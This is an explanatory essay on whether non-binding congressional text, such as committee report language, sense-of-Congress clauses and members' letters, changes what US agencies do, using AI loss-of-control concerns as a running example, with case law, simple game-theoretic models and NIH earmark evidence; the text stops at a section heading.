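# Do non-binding congressional statements about catastrophic AI risk change what US agencies do?

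## What Congress says to agencies without making law

The United States Congress gives federal agencies binding orders by passing statutes. A statute needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the President, or enough votes in both chambers to override a veto. Congress also produces a great deal of text that lacks the force of law, including opinions, explanations, requests, warnings, and instructions that look like orders. In *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*, Garvey and Stiff (2023), attorneys at the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, write that statutes can compel an agency, while most other tools work only if they persuade it. Committee subpoenas are one exception.

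A member of Congress who lacks the votes for a law can often get a paragraph into a committee's report instead. This makes non-binding text tempting for anyone who wants the government to prepare for a danger about which most of Congress is undecided.

Loss of control over artificial intelligence means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that is acting against their intentions. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what some person wants. Legislators who worry about loss of control want the phrase itself in congressional text, because an agency that is asked only about "AI risk" can answer with work it already does on cyberattacks or procurement. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) write in *The NDAA* that a mandate from Congress can prompt planning that might otherwise get neglected at the Pentagon, where programs compete fiercely for money and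 leaders' attention. Their example is a mandate written into law, and it is much less obvious whether non-binding statements can have the same effect.

### The yearly cycles

Most of these statements accompany two kinds of annual bill: authorization bills, which create or continue programs and set policy for them, and appropriations bills, which fund them.

Defense has the most dependable authorization, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress had enacted for 64 fiscal years in a row as of fiscal 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the process usually starts when the President sends a budget request in early February. The House and Senate armed services committees question senior officials at hearings, then amend and vote on drafts in late April or May, in sessions called markups. Each chamber debates its version, and negotiators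 from both settle the differences, ideally before the new fiscal year starts on October 1. The finished act does not fund the Pentagon. Its money comes through the appropriations committees, which write twelve regular bills a year to fund most of the government. When those bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a law that extends earlier funding. Aherne (2023), in *Appropriations Report Language*, notes that continuing resolutions in recent years have typically come with no report language, even when they ran for a full year.

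A committee report is the document a committee publishes with its bill to explain the bill and instruct agencies. Streeter (2005) explains in *Appropriations Bills* that the relevant subcommittee's staff usually write appropriations reports at the chair's direction. They draw on agencies' detailed budget justifications, letters from outside groups, and "language requests" that members submit in late winter or early spring. Aherne adds that when a member wants wording in the bill, the subcommittee may put a version of it in the report instead.

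Each chamber's committee can write its own report, and the two may conflict. The negotiators who produce the final bill therefore agree on a joint explanatory statement, which explains what they decided and is usually treated as the best evidence of what Congress meant. If it doesn't address a subject, the committee reports' instructions on that subject generally stand. For example, the negotiators on the fiscal 2023 agriculture bill told agencies to give the House report the same weight as the joint statement unless the two conflicted. Finding out what Congress told an agency in a given year may therefore require reading the act, both committee reports and the joint statement.

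### From findings to remarks at a hearing

Congress can put the same worry to an agency in several forms. Suppose the worry is loss of control.

The most formal non-binding statements appear in the text of a statute. A finding states a fact or judgment that Congress gives as a reason for legislating, for example that some AI systems may become hard to shut down. A sense-of-Congress clause states an opinion, such as that the Commerce Department should study the problem. A statement of policy declares an aim, such as keeping advanced systems under human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* groups all three under "prefatory statements". They pass both chambers and go to the President with the rest of the bill, but as usually worded they don't order any official to do anything.

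According to *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (Davis 2019), clauses that state Congress's opinion have no legal force, even in an enacted law. Congress can also state its opinion in a free-standing resolution, which both chambers adopt and which does not go to the President. Davis writes that agencies still monitor such statements because they may be an early sign that Congress will change the law if agencies don't act on them. The strength of that signal therefore depends on how likely Congress is to follow through.

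Report language is less formal than a sense-of-Congress clause, since neither chamber votes on it as law, but it is often far more demanding. The Congressional Research Service's companion *Defense Primer* (2025) on how to read the NDAA divides the "items of special interest" in defense reports into two types. Nondirective items give the committee's views and concerns. In directive items, which the armed services committees call directive report language, the committee tells a particular person to take a particular action by a particular date.

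Appropriators use report language to steer money as well. In a fiscal 2023 bill, the House committee proposed $225,060,000 for a health department account covering birth defects and disabilities, and only the accompanying report divided the money among specific purposes. Appropriators can also use a looser version, the soft earmark, to urge an agency to spend on a named subject without fixing the sum in law. Congress can make such instructions law through incorporation by reference, in which a sentence in the statute gives legal force to text printed elsewhere.

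Members of Congress can write to agencies without a committee vote. Basumallik and colleagues recount that in March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff-level briefing within 60 days on the department's plans for a new AI steering committee. Much like a directive, the letter named an official, set a deadline and suggested topics, but it came from only one senator. Individual members depend mostly on an agency's voluntary cooperation. Committee chairs have more leverage because, as Garvey and Stiff note, committee rules typically give them considerable power to compel disclosure.

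Remarks at hearings are the least formal. A member can press an official about loss of control over AI and get a promise on the record, but nothing more may come of it unless someone follows up.

### What the verbs signal

Committees choose their verbs carefully and sometimes negotiate them with the agency. By convention, they use "notes" and "is aware" to put a subject on the record without requesting anything, and "is concerned" to add a warning. They use "supports", "encourages" and "urges" to state a preference that the agency can decline to follow, and "expects" when they presume it will act. They use "directs", "instructs" and "shall" to give instructions. But Aherne stresses that a directive's meaning depends on its context and on the committee's relations with the agency, and quotes the budget scholar Allen Schick's view that agencies do not lightly disregard even the most permissive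 words.

A committee can use verbs of different strength in a single paragraph. In a 2022 report, the House Appropriations Committee expected the Food and Drug Administration to finish reviewing a study of blood donors, encouraged it to issue updated recommendations, and directed it to report to Congress within 180 days. The House Armed Services Committee does something similar in *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft that its subcommittee on cyber and innovation prepared in May 2026. The committee encourages the Pentagon to explore investing in a way of linking computer chips, and directs it to give a briefing on the subject by January 31, 2027. In both cases, the committee used its strongest verb to request a report or briefing and a softer one to request a change in policy or spending. Two examples don't establish a rule, but readers who see "directs"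 should check what the committee has directed the agency to do.

### One directive, line by line

The same draft contains a four-sentence request for a briefing on shelf-stable blood. The last sentence introduces a list.

The directive opens with the committee's attitude. The committee "supports" work on shelf-stable blood by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious early research, and names the program. Many directives open with a concern instead. In the next item, on biotechnology threats, the committee "remains concerned" about gaps in American defenses. In the second sentence of the blood directive, the committee gives its reason, which is that quick access to blood at the front could save soldiers' lives.

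The operative sentence comes next, beginning "Therefore". It names an official, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, which leaves less room to dispute who should handle the request. *DOD Should Collect More Stakeholder Input and Performance Data* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Pentagon's legislative affairs office assigns such requests and how often the recipients object. Officials in one part of the department said they typically contest between a quarter and half of the requests they get.

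The sentence also specifies a briefing, which need not produce any document the public can read. The briefing is due to the House Armed Services Committee alone by March 1, 2027. Some neighboring items call instead for a report to all the congressional defense committees.

The list sets out five required contents:

1. the current state of the research and prototypes;
2. efforts to commercialize it, including who in government or industry might take it over;
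3. obstacles to commercialization, with a plan to address them;
4. the expected benefits, including cost savings and a numerical estimate of lives saved;
5. a plan for getting the product into use.

Two of the five call for plans, which require more of the Pentagon than a status update does because someone has to decide, at least on paper, what should happen next. But the committee has not provided money here, ordered the Pentagon to field the product, or attached a penalty to a missed deadline.

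### Why the committees do not wait for the law

Several other directives in the draft are due on December 1, 2026. For the previous year's bill, the House committee filed its report on August 19, 2025, and the President signed the act on December 18 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*, 2026). On that timetable, a briefing due on December 1 would come before the bill became law. A committee that sets such dates expects the Pentagon to start work based on the report alone.

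The report is the committee's own document. The full House does not amend it, and the committee can ask for its briefing without waiting for House and Senate negotiators to agree on it. In *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, Miller (2026), writing for an electromagnetic warfare association that had backed one directive, told readers that it "takes effect immediately". AFSA, a lenders' trade group, makes much the same claim about a directive on military lending rules in *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026), and adds that the language should therefore remain in the final act. AFSA is mistaken on that last point, because the directive was written for the report and was never in the bill.

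Both groups were publicizing their own successes, so government sources are better evidence. For its study of Pentagon reporting, GAO used a definition that Congress wrote into the fiscal 2021 defense act, which covers requirements in a committee report on the bill "as reported" by either armed services committee. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy for Congressional Authorization and Appropriations Reporting Requirements* (2008), an internal instruction that GAO still cited in 2022, makes it policy to take appropriate action on concerns that Congress expresses in House, Senate and conference reports. The Congressional Research Service finds that officials generally regard directive report language as a mandate, although it does not bind them and courts will not enforce it on its own.

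Legislative affairs officials told GAO that identifying and assigning new requirements can take them three to six months, but seven of the eleven Pentagon components that GAO interviewed said they could find their own in days or weeks.

Instructions in appropriations reports mostly concern money that an agency does not have until a bill passes, and a later joint explanatory statement can overrule them. An armed services committee that requests a briefing, by contrast, is asking for officials' time, which the Pentagon already has.

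Directives are easy to add, which also limits what an agency can infer from one about Congress. The lending directive came from one member, Representative Harrigan, and passed by voice vote in a large bundle of amendments. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a list of bundled amendments from the same markup, shows that other members added directives the same way. An official can infer from a directive that a member cared about the subject and that the committee did not object, but not that Congress has made it a priority.

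### Four levels of response

An agency can respond to a non-binding statement at four levels, and each needs its own evidence.

| Level | What the agency does | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|
| A reply | Answers the committee by letter or in a briefing | A dated letter, or confirmation that the briefing took place |
| A document | Produces a report, plan, strategy or guideline | The text itself, checked against the contents the committee asked for |
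| Money spent | Commits funds or staff to the subject | Contracts, grants or hires beyond what the agency had already planned |
| A lasting priority | Keeps the work going without being pushed | The agency's own budget requests and staffing over several years, including after the sponsor has moved on |

For the blood directive, a timely briefing to the committee by the Under Secretary's staff would count as a reply, and a written plan for getting the product into use would count as a document. Continued DARPA spending would not by itself show that the directive had an effect, because the program existed before the committee mentioned it. The directive could be credited with an effect only if the Pentagon committed money or staff that it had not already planned to commit.

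If an agency helped negotiate the wording of an instruction, it is even harder to tell whether the instruction changed what the agency did. The agency may have already wanted to do what the committee asked.

The Pentagon's own records are most useful for tracking responses at the bottom of the scale. When a component finishes a report, its staff upload a copy and the transmittal letter to a tracking system, then ask the legislative affairs office to close the requirement. A component that is running late may send an interim report. Closure shows that something went to Congress, but not whether anyone changed a budget or moved staff as a result.

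Congress imposed 513 new reporting requirements on the Pentagon in fiscal 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal 2020, by the department's own count, which covers requirements in both statutes and committee reports. With so many to meet, the staff who prepare a briefing on loss of control of AI might reasonably treat it as one more item to complete.

The law requires the AI steering committee that Senator Banks asked about, but Basumallik and colleagues warn that even so it could become a box-checking exercise. Its senior members could hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult disagreements for later. Basumallik and colleagues see more potential in the eleven months between the report's deadline and the committee's expiry, when officials could put the report's findings into practice. The law sets no deliverables for most of that period, so they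 expect that members of Congress would have to keep the work moving with letters, hearings and requests for briefings.

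## Why an agency might obey words that courts will not enforce

An agency that ignores a committee report breaks no law. Courts have held this for decades, and so has the Comptroller General, who heads GAO and rules on the use of federal money. But both have warned that the agency may face political consequences, and most theories of why agencies comply start from those consequences.

### Directions without legal force

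The rule got its modern wording from a dispute over a fighter plane. In 1974, House and Senate negotiators wrote in the statement explaining a defense appropriations bill that the Navy should use its money to adapt whichever new fighter the Air Force selected. The Air Force selected the F-16, but the Navy chose a design based on the losing aircraft, and that design became the F/A-18. LTV Aerospace, which had hoped to build a carrier version of the F-16, protested to the Comptroller General.

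In *LTV Aerospace Corp* (1975), the Comptroller General held that the law did not require the Navy to follow the negotiators' instruction. Congress had appropriated a lump sum (a single amount for a broad purpose) and had not put the restriction in the act. Congress knows how to write restrictions into statutes, so leaving one out suggests that it did not mean to bind the agency. The Comptroller General added that agencies still have a practical duty to respect clear instructions and risk strained relations with Congress if they don't.

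Three years later, the Supreme Court decided a case in which committees had told an agency to do something a statute forbade. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam in 1967. In 1973 a biologist discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the stretch of river the dam would flood. A few months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which requires every agency to ensure that its actions do not jeopardize a listed species. The Interior Department listed the fish in October 1975. The Senate Appropriations Committee still directed TVA in 1976 to finish the dam "as promptly as possible in the public interest", and in 1977 it called for funds to complete such projects even if the Act prohibited it. The House and Senate committees also recommended $2 million to move the snail darter and other threatened species elsewhere.

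In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Court voted six to three to stop the nearly finished Tellico Dam, on which Congress had spent more than $100 million. Chief Justice Burger found nothing in the appropriations acts that exempted the dam. The acts did not name it, because its money was a small part of TVA's lump sum. A member of Congress could have learned of the conflict only by studying the appropriations committees' proceedings. Those committees also had no jurisdiction over endangered species, and Burger saw no sign that Congress as a whole knew what the committees had written.

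TVA followed those instructions willingly because it wanted to finish the dam. It told the committees year after year that the Act did not apply, and they then put that view in their reports. The agency was influencing the committees, so Tellico should not be counted as a case of an agency obeying Congress. Still, the reports were a good guide to what Congress would do next. In 1979 it exempted the dam by statute, and TVA closed the gates.

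*Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) concerned a program that the Indian Health Service had ended. The agency had provided services to disabled Native American children in the Southwest and paid for them from its annual lump sum. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) note that Congress had never specifically authorized or required the program. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the agency redirected the staff in 1985 from a regional effort to a national one. The children sued and won in two lower courts, but the justices unanimously ruled against them.

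Justice Souter reasoned that Congress appropriates a lump sum to let an agency adapt to changing circumstances. Dividing the money means weighing programs against each other, which the agency is better placed to do than a judge. The Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge agency decisions in court, therefore gave judges no power to review the choice, so long as the agency spent the money on purposes the law allowed. Souter also adopted the *LTV* formula on committee reports almost word for word. But he observed that ignoring what Congress expects "may expose [an agency] to grave political consequences".

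Lawrence (2024) argues that the Court relied partly on a tradition that never existed, in which courts refused to review how agencies divide lump sums. The government first made this argument explicitly in its lawyer's rebuttal at oral argument. If Lawrence is right, courts should be more willing to ask whether an agency's spending choice was arbitrary. A committee's instruction would still not be law, because the rule on committee reports has separate support in *LTV* and earlier appeals court decisions.

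In *Cherokee Nation of Oklahoma v. Leavitt* (2005), the government relied on committee reports to justify not paying two tribes in full. The tribes had contracted to run health services that the Indian Health Service would otherwise have provided, and the government had promised to cover their administrative costs for fiscal years 1994 through 1997. The government said Congress had not appropriated enough money. But Congress had appropriated between $1.277 billion and $1.419 billion a year for the agency, with no relevant restriction in the statutes. The lower caps the government relied on appeared only in committee reports. The Court held that those caps did not bind anyone, so the money was legally available and the government had to pay as promised.

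An agency can therefore follow a committee's figures and still lose in court if a contract or statute requires something else. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but objected to the majority's use of a Senate report on another point. He pointed out that staff write the report, and that committee members need not vote on its text and probably do not read all of it.

Lower courts have applied the same rule to demands for reports. The Congressional Research Service describes one such case in *Regular Appropriations Acts* (2021). A 2013 act gave the FBI $500,000 to review how it had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and the explanatory statement ordered the bureau to report the results to the appropriations committees. A group later sued, alleging that the FBI's report left out new evidence. The judge dismissed the case because the act funded a review but did not require a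 report, though the FBI had produced one.

### Turning a report's figures into law

Congress can make such text binding by incorporating it into a statute by reference. In 2008 the Comptroller General examined seven provisions of that year's appropriations act that referred to amounts in an explanatory statement. One gave a federal library and museum agency $268,193,000, of which $18,610,000 was for projects "in the amounts specified in the explanatory statement". Another provided $69,451,000 for small-business initiatives and made the statement's terms and conditions binding as well as its amounts.

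In *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008* (2008), the Comptroller General ruled that all seven provisions bound the agencies. The law referred expressly to the statement, which was already in the *Congressional Record* when Congress passed the bill, so anyone could look up the exact amounts. The Congressional Research Service traces this method to an English case of 1607, in which a court enforced a will that relied on figures in other documents. The Service found only one judge who had considered the method for an appropriations act. That judge accepted it in a 2001 dispute over milk prices, and the Justice Department has since treated properly incorporated tables as binding.

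Congress used the same technique in its fiscal 2026 act for the Commerce Department and several other agencies. The bill text in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026) provides $400 million for economic development grants and requires the department to divide it according to a table in the explanatory statement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the original home of the federal AI testing center, gets $1,249,239,000 for research and services, of which $405,331,366 must go to projects listed in a table. The bill's paragraph on this NIST funding does not divide the other $844 million or so or mention AI.

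Section 4 of the same act gives the explanatory statement "the same effect" on the allocation of funds and the act's implementation as if a conference committee had written it, which is weaker than it sounds. A conference committee is a temporary panel of House and Senate members who negotiate a final bill. Congress now uses few of them. There were 62 in the 1993–95 Congress and six in the 2017–19 Congress. Leaders usually settle differences by sending amendments back and forth, a procedure that does not require a joint explanatory statement. A committee chair therefore puts a substitute statement in the *Congressional Record*, and a clause like section 4 sets how much weight the statement carries.

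The clause matters when a court interprets an ambiguous phrase. Without it, judges might dismiss the substitute as a few legislators' opinion instead of giving it the weight of a conference statement. An appeals court did much the same in 1989 with a statement on the 1978 bankruptcy law, partly because no conference committee had produced it.

But a genuine conference statement is not law either, so giving another document "the same effect" does not make its instructions binding. The FBI case involved an act with this kind of clause, as did a case about Job Corps, the federal training program. In the Job Corps case, a contractor complained that the Labor Department had ignored an instruction to give "due consideration" to high-performing incumbents, and lost.

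In the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Cole* (2026), which covers the Treasury and other agencies, the committees write that an earlier House report has the same weight as the statement and "should be complied with". Negotiators on the fiscal 2023 agriculture bill used much the same wording. The statement has no legal force, so it gives the House report none. But agencies do learn from it that negotiators from both chambers now support the House committee's instructions.

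### The bargain behind committee vetoes

Agencies have kept asking committees for permission even though the Supreme Court ruled that committees cannot require it. In *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005), the Congressional Research Service traces the practice to the Second World War. The Navy needed land quickly, and Congress did not have time to pass a law for each purchase. In 1943 Navy Secretary Frank Knox promised to reach agreement with the House and Senate naval committees before making final commitments. Congress wrote the promise into law the next year. In exchange, it authorized lump sums instead of listing individual projects.

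Such an arrangement is called a committee veto, because the agency cannot act if the committee refuses. Presidents disliked it. In 1951 Harry Truman vetoed a bill that would have extended the Navy's procedure to the other services. He complained of delay and of Congress's growing role in carrying out the laws. The House voted 312 to 68 to override him. Representative Carl Vinson, who led the armed services committee, argued that the reviews saved money, citing a $30 million aircraft engine plant that the Navy dropped after the committee made it reconsider existing facilities.

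In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down every form of legislative veto. To control people outside the legislative branch, Congress must pass a bill through both chambers and present it to the President. Yet agencies continued to seek congressional approval for some decisions, especially reprogramming, or moving money within an appropriations account. Presidents object to these requirements when they sign bills, but their own departments instruct staff in budget manuals to obtain the approvals.

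A 1984 dispute over NASA's spending shows why. President Reagan objected to a provision that let NASA exceed certain spending caps only with the appropriations committees' approval. House appropriators responded by proposing to remove both the approval requirement and NASA's authority to exceed the caps, so NASA would have needed a new law each time it wanted to exceed one. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the committees proposing that they move the caps out of the statute and into the conference report. In return, NASA would promise not to exceed them without the committees' approval.

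Beggs gave up a legal right that NASA had just won because it was worth less than the flexibility the committees could take away. Committees have similar leverage whenever they fund an agency through a lump sum and put the details in a report, because they can put those details in the next statute if the agency ignores the report. This threat doesn't require cutting the agency's budget, and it remains useful even when the committees like the agency's work.

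### When compliance pays

*The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes a long-standing view that annual appropriations and congressional oversight provide most of the enforcement that courts provide in other areas of law. An agency has to ask Congress for money every year, so it has a reason to police itself. A simple repeated game makes the argument more precise.

Each year, a committee puts an instruction in its report and the agency decides whether to comply. If the agency refuses, the committee may find out and punish it in the next bill. Let *c* be what complying costs the agency, *p* the chance that it is caught and punished, and *L* the budget loss it fears, including the value of any flexibility it would lose. The agency complies when

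*c* < *p* × *L*

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how this works.

Suppose a committee asks for a report on loss of control over AI that would take $150,000 of staff time to write. A missed deadline is easy to notice, so the agency estimates a 50% chance of being caught and punished, at a loss of $2 million. Refusing would cost it $1 million on average, so it writes the report. Appropriators have made missed reports especially easy to spot. In the statement covering the Treasury, printed in the Congressional Record, they order each agency to send the committees a list of every report and briefing it owes, with the due date and the office responsible.

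Now suppose that the committee also urges the agency to move $20 million into research on loss of control. The agency would get some useful research for the money but would have to give up work that it ranks higher, so it thinks it would lose, say, $8 million in value overall. Refusal is also harder to detect, because the agency can describe existing cybersecurity research as relevant to loss of control. If the chance of punishment is 20% and the agency fears losing $10 million if punished, its expected loss from refusing is $2 million. That is less than the $8 million it would lose by complying, so it leaves the money where it is.

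A more determined committee could hold hearings and demand project-level spending figures, which might raise the chance of punishment to 80% and the feared loss to $15 million. Refusing would then cost the agency $12 million on average, so it would fund the program.

The committee has to be willing to carry out its threat. Punishing an agency takes staff time, can hurt programs that members support, and cannot undo the refusal. If the two dealt with each other only once, the committee would let the matter drop, and the agency would expect it to. Repeated dealings give the committee a reason to punish, because doing so can preserve the agency's future obedience. Suppose that punishing takes 25 units of effort, that obedience is worth 10 units a year, and that letting one refusal pass would end obedience for good. If the committee values each year at 80% of the year before, future obedience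 is worth 10 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40 units, so it punishes. If it values each year at only 50% of the year before, perhaps because its chair will soon leave, future obedience is worth 10 units, so it lets the refusal pass.

### A White House that punishes compliance

Agencies also answer to the President, whose budget office reviews their requests before Congress sees them, and who can dismiss many of their leaders. Suppose the White House opposes work on loss of control. Complying with the committee now carries an extra expected cost, which is the chance *q* that the White House notices multiplied by the loss *W* that it would impose. The agency complies when

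*c* + *q* × *W* < *p* × *L*

A report that goes quietly to a committee may attract little attention at the White House. If it carries a 10% chance of a $5 million loss, the expected extra cost is $500,000. That brings the total to $650,000, less than the $1 million that refusing would cost, so the agency writes the report. A new program would show up in the budget office's figures. A 60% chance of a $15 million loss adds an expected $9 million, for a total of $17 million, which is more than even the determined committee can threaten.

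| Illustrative figures | Report | Program, ordinary committee | Program, determined committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | $0.15 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Chance of being caught and punished | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Budget loss feared | $2 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Expected loss from refusing | $1 million | $2 million | $12 million |
| Does the agency comply? | Yes | No | Yes |
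| Added cost if the White House objects | $0.5 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Does it still comply? | Yes | No | No |

With the same $5 million penalty, the agency would stop writing the report once the chance of White House punishment passed 17%. The chance could easily be higher than that for a public report that might make the news. The agency might also write a thin report that meets the committee's deadline without annoying anyone at the White House. Since 2025 the administration has even withheld money that Congress appropriated by statute, which suggests that *W* can be large compared with what a committee can threaten.

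The model leaves out a good deal. Officials rarely quantify their fears, and some follow committee reports out of habit, a sense of duty or, at the Pentagon, written policy. An agency may also want to do what the committee asks, as TVA did over Tellico, and then no threat is needed. Researchers therefore learn most from instructions the agency would have preferred to refuse.

### Statements as forecasts

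An agency might also respond to a non-binding statement because the statement reveals what Congress thinks. Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner, two law professors, make this argument in *Soft Law* (2008). They use the term for rules that a lawmaking body issues without the formal steps that would make them binding, and their main examples from Congress are resolutions. They argue that agencies, courts and the public can use what they learn about Congress's views to predict what it may later enact, and that people who expect a law may adjust before it passes.

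This account doesn't depend on anyone punishing the agency for ignoring the statement. Suppose that an agency could prepare for oversight of advanced AI now for $3 million, or wait and do it in a rush for $10 million if Congress passes a law. It should prepare now if it thinks the chance of a law is above 30%. (These figures are invented too.)

Suppose that ten out of every 100 subjects of this kind lead to a law. If Congress is selective, it might make statements about six of those ten and only nine of the other 90. An official who sees a statement would then put the chance of a law at 6 in 15, or 40%, and start preparing. But if Congress makes statements freely, it might make them about nine of the ten and 54 of the other 90. The chance of a law after a statement would then be 9 in 63, or about 14%, and the agency would wait.

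The objection that these statements are cheap talk is a doubt that Congress will follow them with a law. In game theory, cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice or commitment from the sender. A member of Congress who worries about loss of control would like agencies to believe that a law is coming whether or not it is, and officials who know this may discount what the member says. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still convey some information if the sender and receiver want similar enough things. A committee and an agency sometimes do, since both may prefer a voluntary change to a rigid statute that takes years to pass and is hard to amend.

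The objection is stronger against committee reports than against the resolutions that Gersen and Posner mainly had in mind. At least one full chamber has to adopt a resolution, but a single member's request can be enough to put a paragraph in a report. Report language can even be evidence that a law is unlikely, since its sponsors may have lacked the votes to pass one.

### Predictions

If agencies comply because they fear committees, they should produce replies and documents far more often than they commit new money. They should also respond more to the committee that writes their budget than to other members of Congress. Agencies funded mostly by fees should respond less than those that depend on annual appropriations. An instruction should lose force when its sponsor leaves or the committee stops asking about it.

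A harder test is what happens when report language disappears or the President tells agencies to disregard it. If the language caused the spending, the spending should fall. If the spending continues, the agency probably wanted the work anyway or had other reasons to keep paying for it. White House opposition should end costly programs before it ends reports, although the reports may come later and be vaguer.

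If agencies treat these statements as forecasts of legislation, they should respond more when a bill on the same subject is advancing and lose interest when it dies, even if the same committee still controls their money. They should also respond more to a sense-of-Congress resolution that both chambers adopt than to a paragraph in an appropriations report. If agencies instead fear punishment, they should respond more to the report, because the people behind it will write their next budget. If the statements are just talk, agencies that receive them should behave no differently from similar agencies that don't.

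Committees should find it especially hard to oversee preparation for rare dangers. In most years the catastrophe does not happen, so an agency that has neglected it looks much like one that has prepared. A committee can see that a report on loss of control is late, but may have no easy way to tell whether the agency could cope with an actual loss of control. The chance of being caught unprepared is therefore low where preparation costs the most, and the model predicts that agencies will write about such dangers more readily than they spend money on them.

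## Statistical studies of whether agencies respond

If agencies fear the committees that fund them, their spending on a subject should change after a committee writes about it. To test this, researchers need many instructions of the same kind, an outcome they can count, and similar subjects that the committees did not write about. Medical research offers all three, so the best statistical evidence on report language concerns rare diseases.

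### Soft earmarks for 955 diseases

In *Can private money buy public science*, Hegde and Sampat studied how lobbyists and Congress influence the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. The NIH was spending nearly $30 billion a year at the time. Hegde and Sampat followed 955 rare diseases, including Huntington's disease, cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease, from 1998 to 2008.

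For each disease and year, Hegde and Sampat counted the soft earmarks (here, passages urging NIH to support research on that disease) in House and Senate appropriations reports, and added up NIH's new grants. They matched grants to diseases by keyword search, then compared their totals for 33 diseases in 2008 with NIH's own figures. They also used disclosures to compile the lobbying spending of dozens of organizations, such as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, that were interested in research on at least one of the diseases.

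Hegde and Sampat compared each disease with itself over time. In effect, they asked whether Huntington's, for example, received more new money in the years after committees mentioned it more often. Comparing diseases that committees mention with those they don't would be misleading, because a disease that kills more people may attract both earmarks and grants. Comparing a disease with itself removes the influence of anything about it that stays the same. Hegde and Sampat also removed changes that affected every disease in a given year, such as growth in NIH's budget, and adjusted for recent deaths, hospital use, scientific publications and earlier grants.

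Diseases gained earmarks after their advocates spent more on lobbying. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* reports that a rise in deaths did not reliably bring earmarks by itself, but lobbying was more effective when deaths had risen or the science had advanced. Committees tended to name the same diseases repeatedly. Lobbying, deaths, hospital use and publications together explain about 6% of the variation in earmarks, or about 60% after allowing for each disease's usual number of earmarks.

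Hegde and Sampat then estimated how new grants changed in the year after an earmark. NIH awards some grants through special calls for proposals on subjects it chooses, and others for unsolicited proposals on subjects scientists choose.

| New NIH grants | Estimated link to the previous year's soft earmarks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All new grants | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Special calls of both kinds | 0.165 | 0.060 |
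| Program announcements, one kind of special call | 0.214 | 0.061 |
| Unsolicited proposals | 0.047 | 0.043 |

A higher number means grants rose proportionally more after earmarks. The notes to the estimates describe the earmark count as a logarithm, but the row labels do not, so it is safer to compare the numbers with each other than to convert them to percentages.

Researchers usually treat an estimate as distinguishable from zero when it is at least about twice its standard error. The link to special calls is well above that threshold, the link to unsolicited proposals is below it, and the link to all new grants is slightly below it. The gap between the estimates for special calls and unsolicited proposals is only about 1.6 times its standard error, if the errors in the two are independent. The data are therefore good evidence that special calls responded to earmarks, but weaker evidence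 that they responded more than other grants did.

### Why NIH answered with special calls

When scientists propose their own projects, expert reviewers score the applications and NIH mostly funds the ones that score well. Officials who wanted to give more of this money to Huntington's research would have to pass over better-scored work on something else. A special call avoids this problem because officials choose the subject before anyone applies. Scientists still compete and reviewers still judge the applications, but every application is on the subject the committee named. NIH can also point to the call to show the committee that it responded.

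Hegde told the *Wall Street Journal* that NIH responds because it needs the appropriators' money (excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding*, 2014).

Grants from the special calls averaged about $2.1 million, compared with just under $1 million for unsolicited proposals, and were more likely to pay for whole research centers. These grants are a response at the third of the four levels, money spent, but they are not evidence of a lasting priority. Hegde and Sampat looked for a response one year after the earmark, and the grants lasted a little over three years on average.

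The estimate for program announcements is the highest of the four, though not reliably higher than the estimate for special calls as a whole. NIH normally uses program announcements to advertise its interest in a subject without setting money aside for it. The other kind of special call, a request for applications, usually comes with its own budget. Some of the response may therefore have come from NIH attracting applicants to a subject, or from applicants using the announcement's terms to describe work they already planned. A keyword search would count both as new money for the disease. But unsolicited grants for a disease did not fall after an earmark, so there is no sign that NIH merely moved existing research from one type of grant to another.

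### What "3 to 15 percent" means

According to NYU Stern, lobbying and earmarks together seem to account for 3 to 15 percent of NIH's new spending on rare diseases, or $30 million to $150 million of every $1 billion in new grants. *Nature*, in a passage that NYU Stern also reprinted, reported instead that lobbying helped to increase new funding by 3 to 15 percent each year. The two versions differ slightly, because if $150 million of $1 billion was due to lobbying, NIH would otherwise have spent $850 million, and the increase was nearly 18 percent. Neither version implies that funding kept growing by 3 to 15 percent year after year.

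The estimate covers lobbying and soft earmarks jointly, so report language may account for only part of it. The estimate also doesn't show that NIH spent more overall. Congress sets the agency's total budget separately, and money for a special call on one disease may have come from research on others.

This did not necessarily make the research worse. In *Can Private Money Buy Public Science*, Hegde and Sampat find that lobbying was more likely to be associated with changes in funding when a disease offered better scientific opportunities, so lobbyists may have been giving Congress and NIH useful information. Hegde and Sampat also stress that little of NIH's work was open to this influence, since special calls made up less than a third of its grants.

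### Did the earmarks cause the grants?

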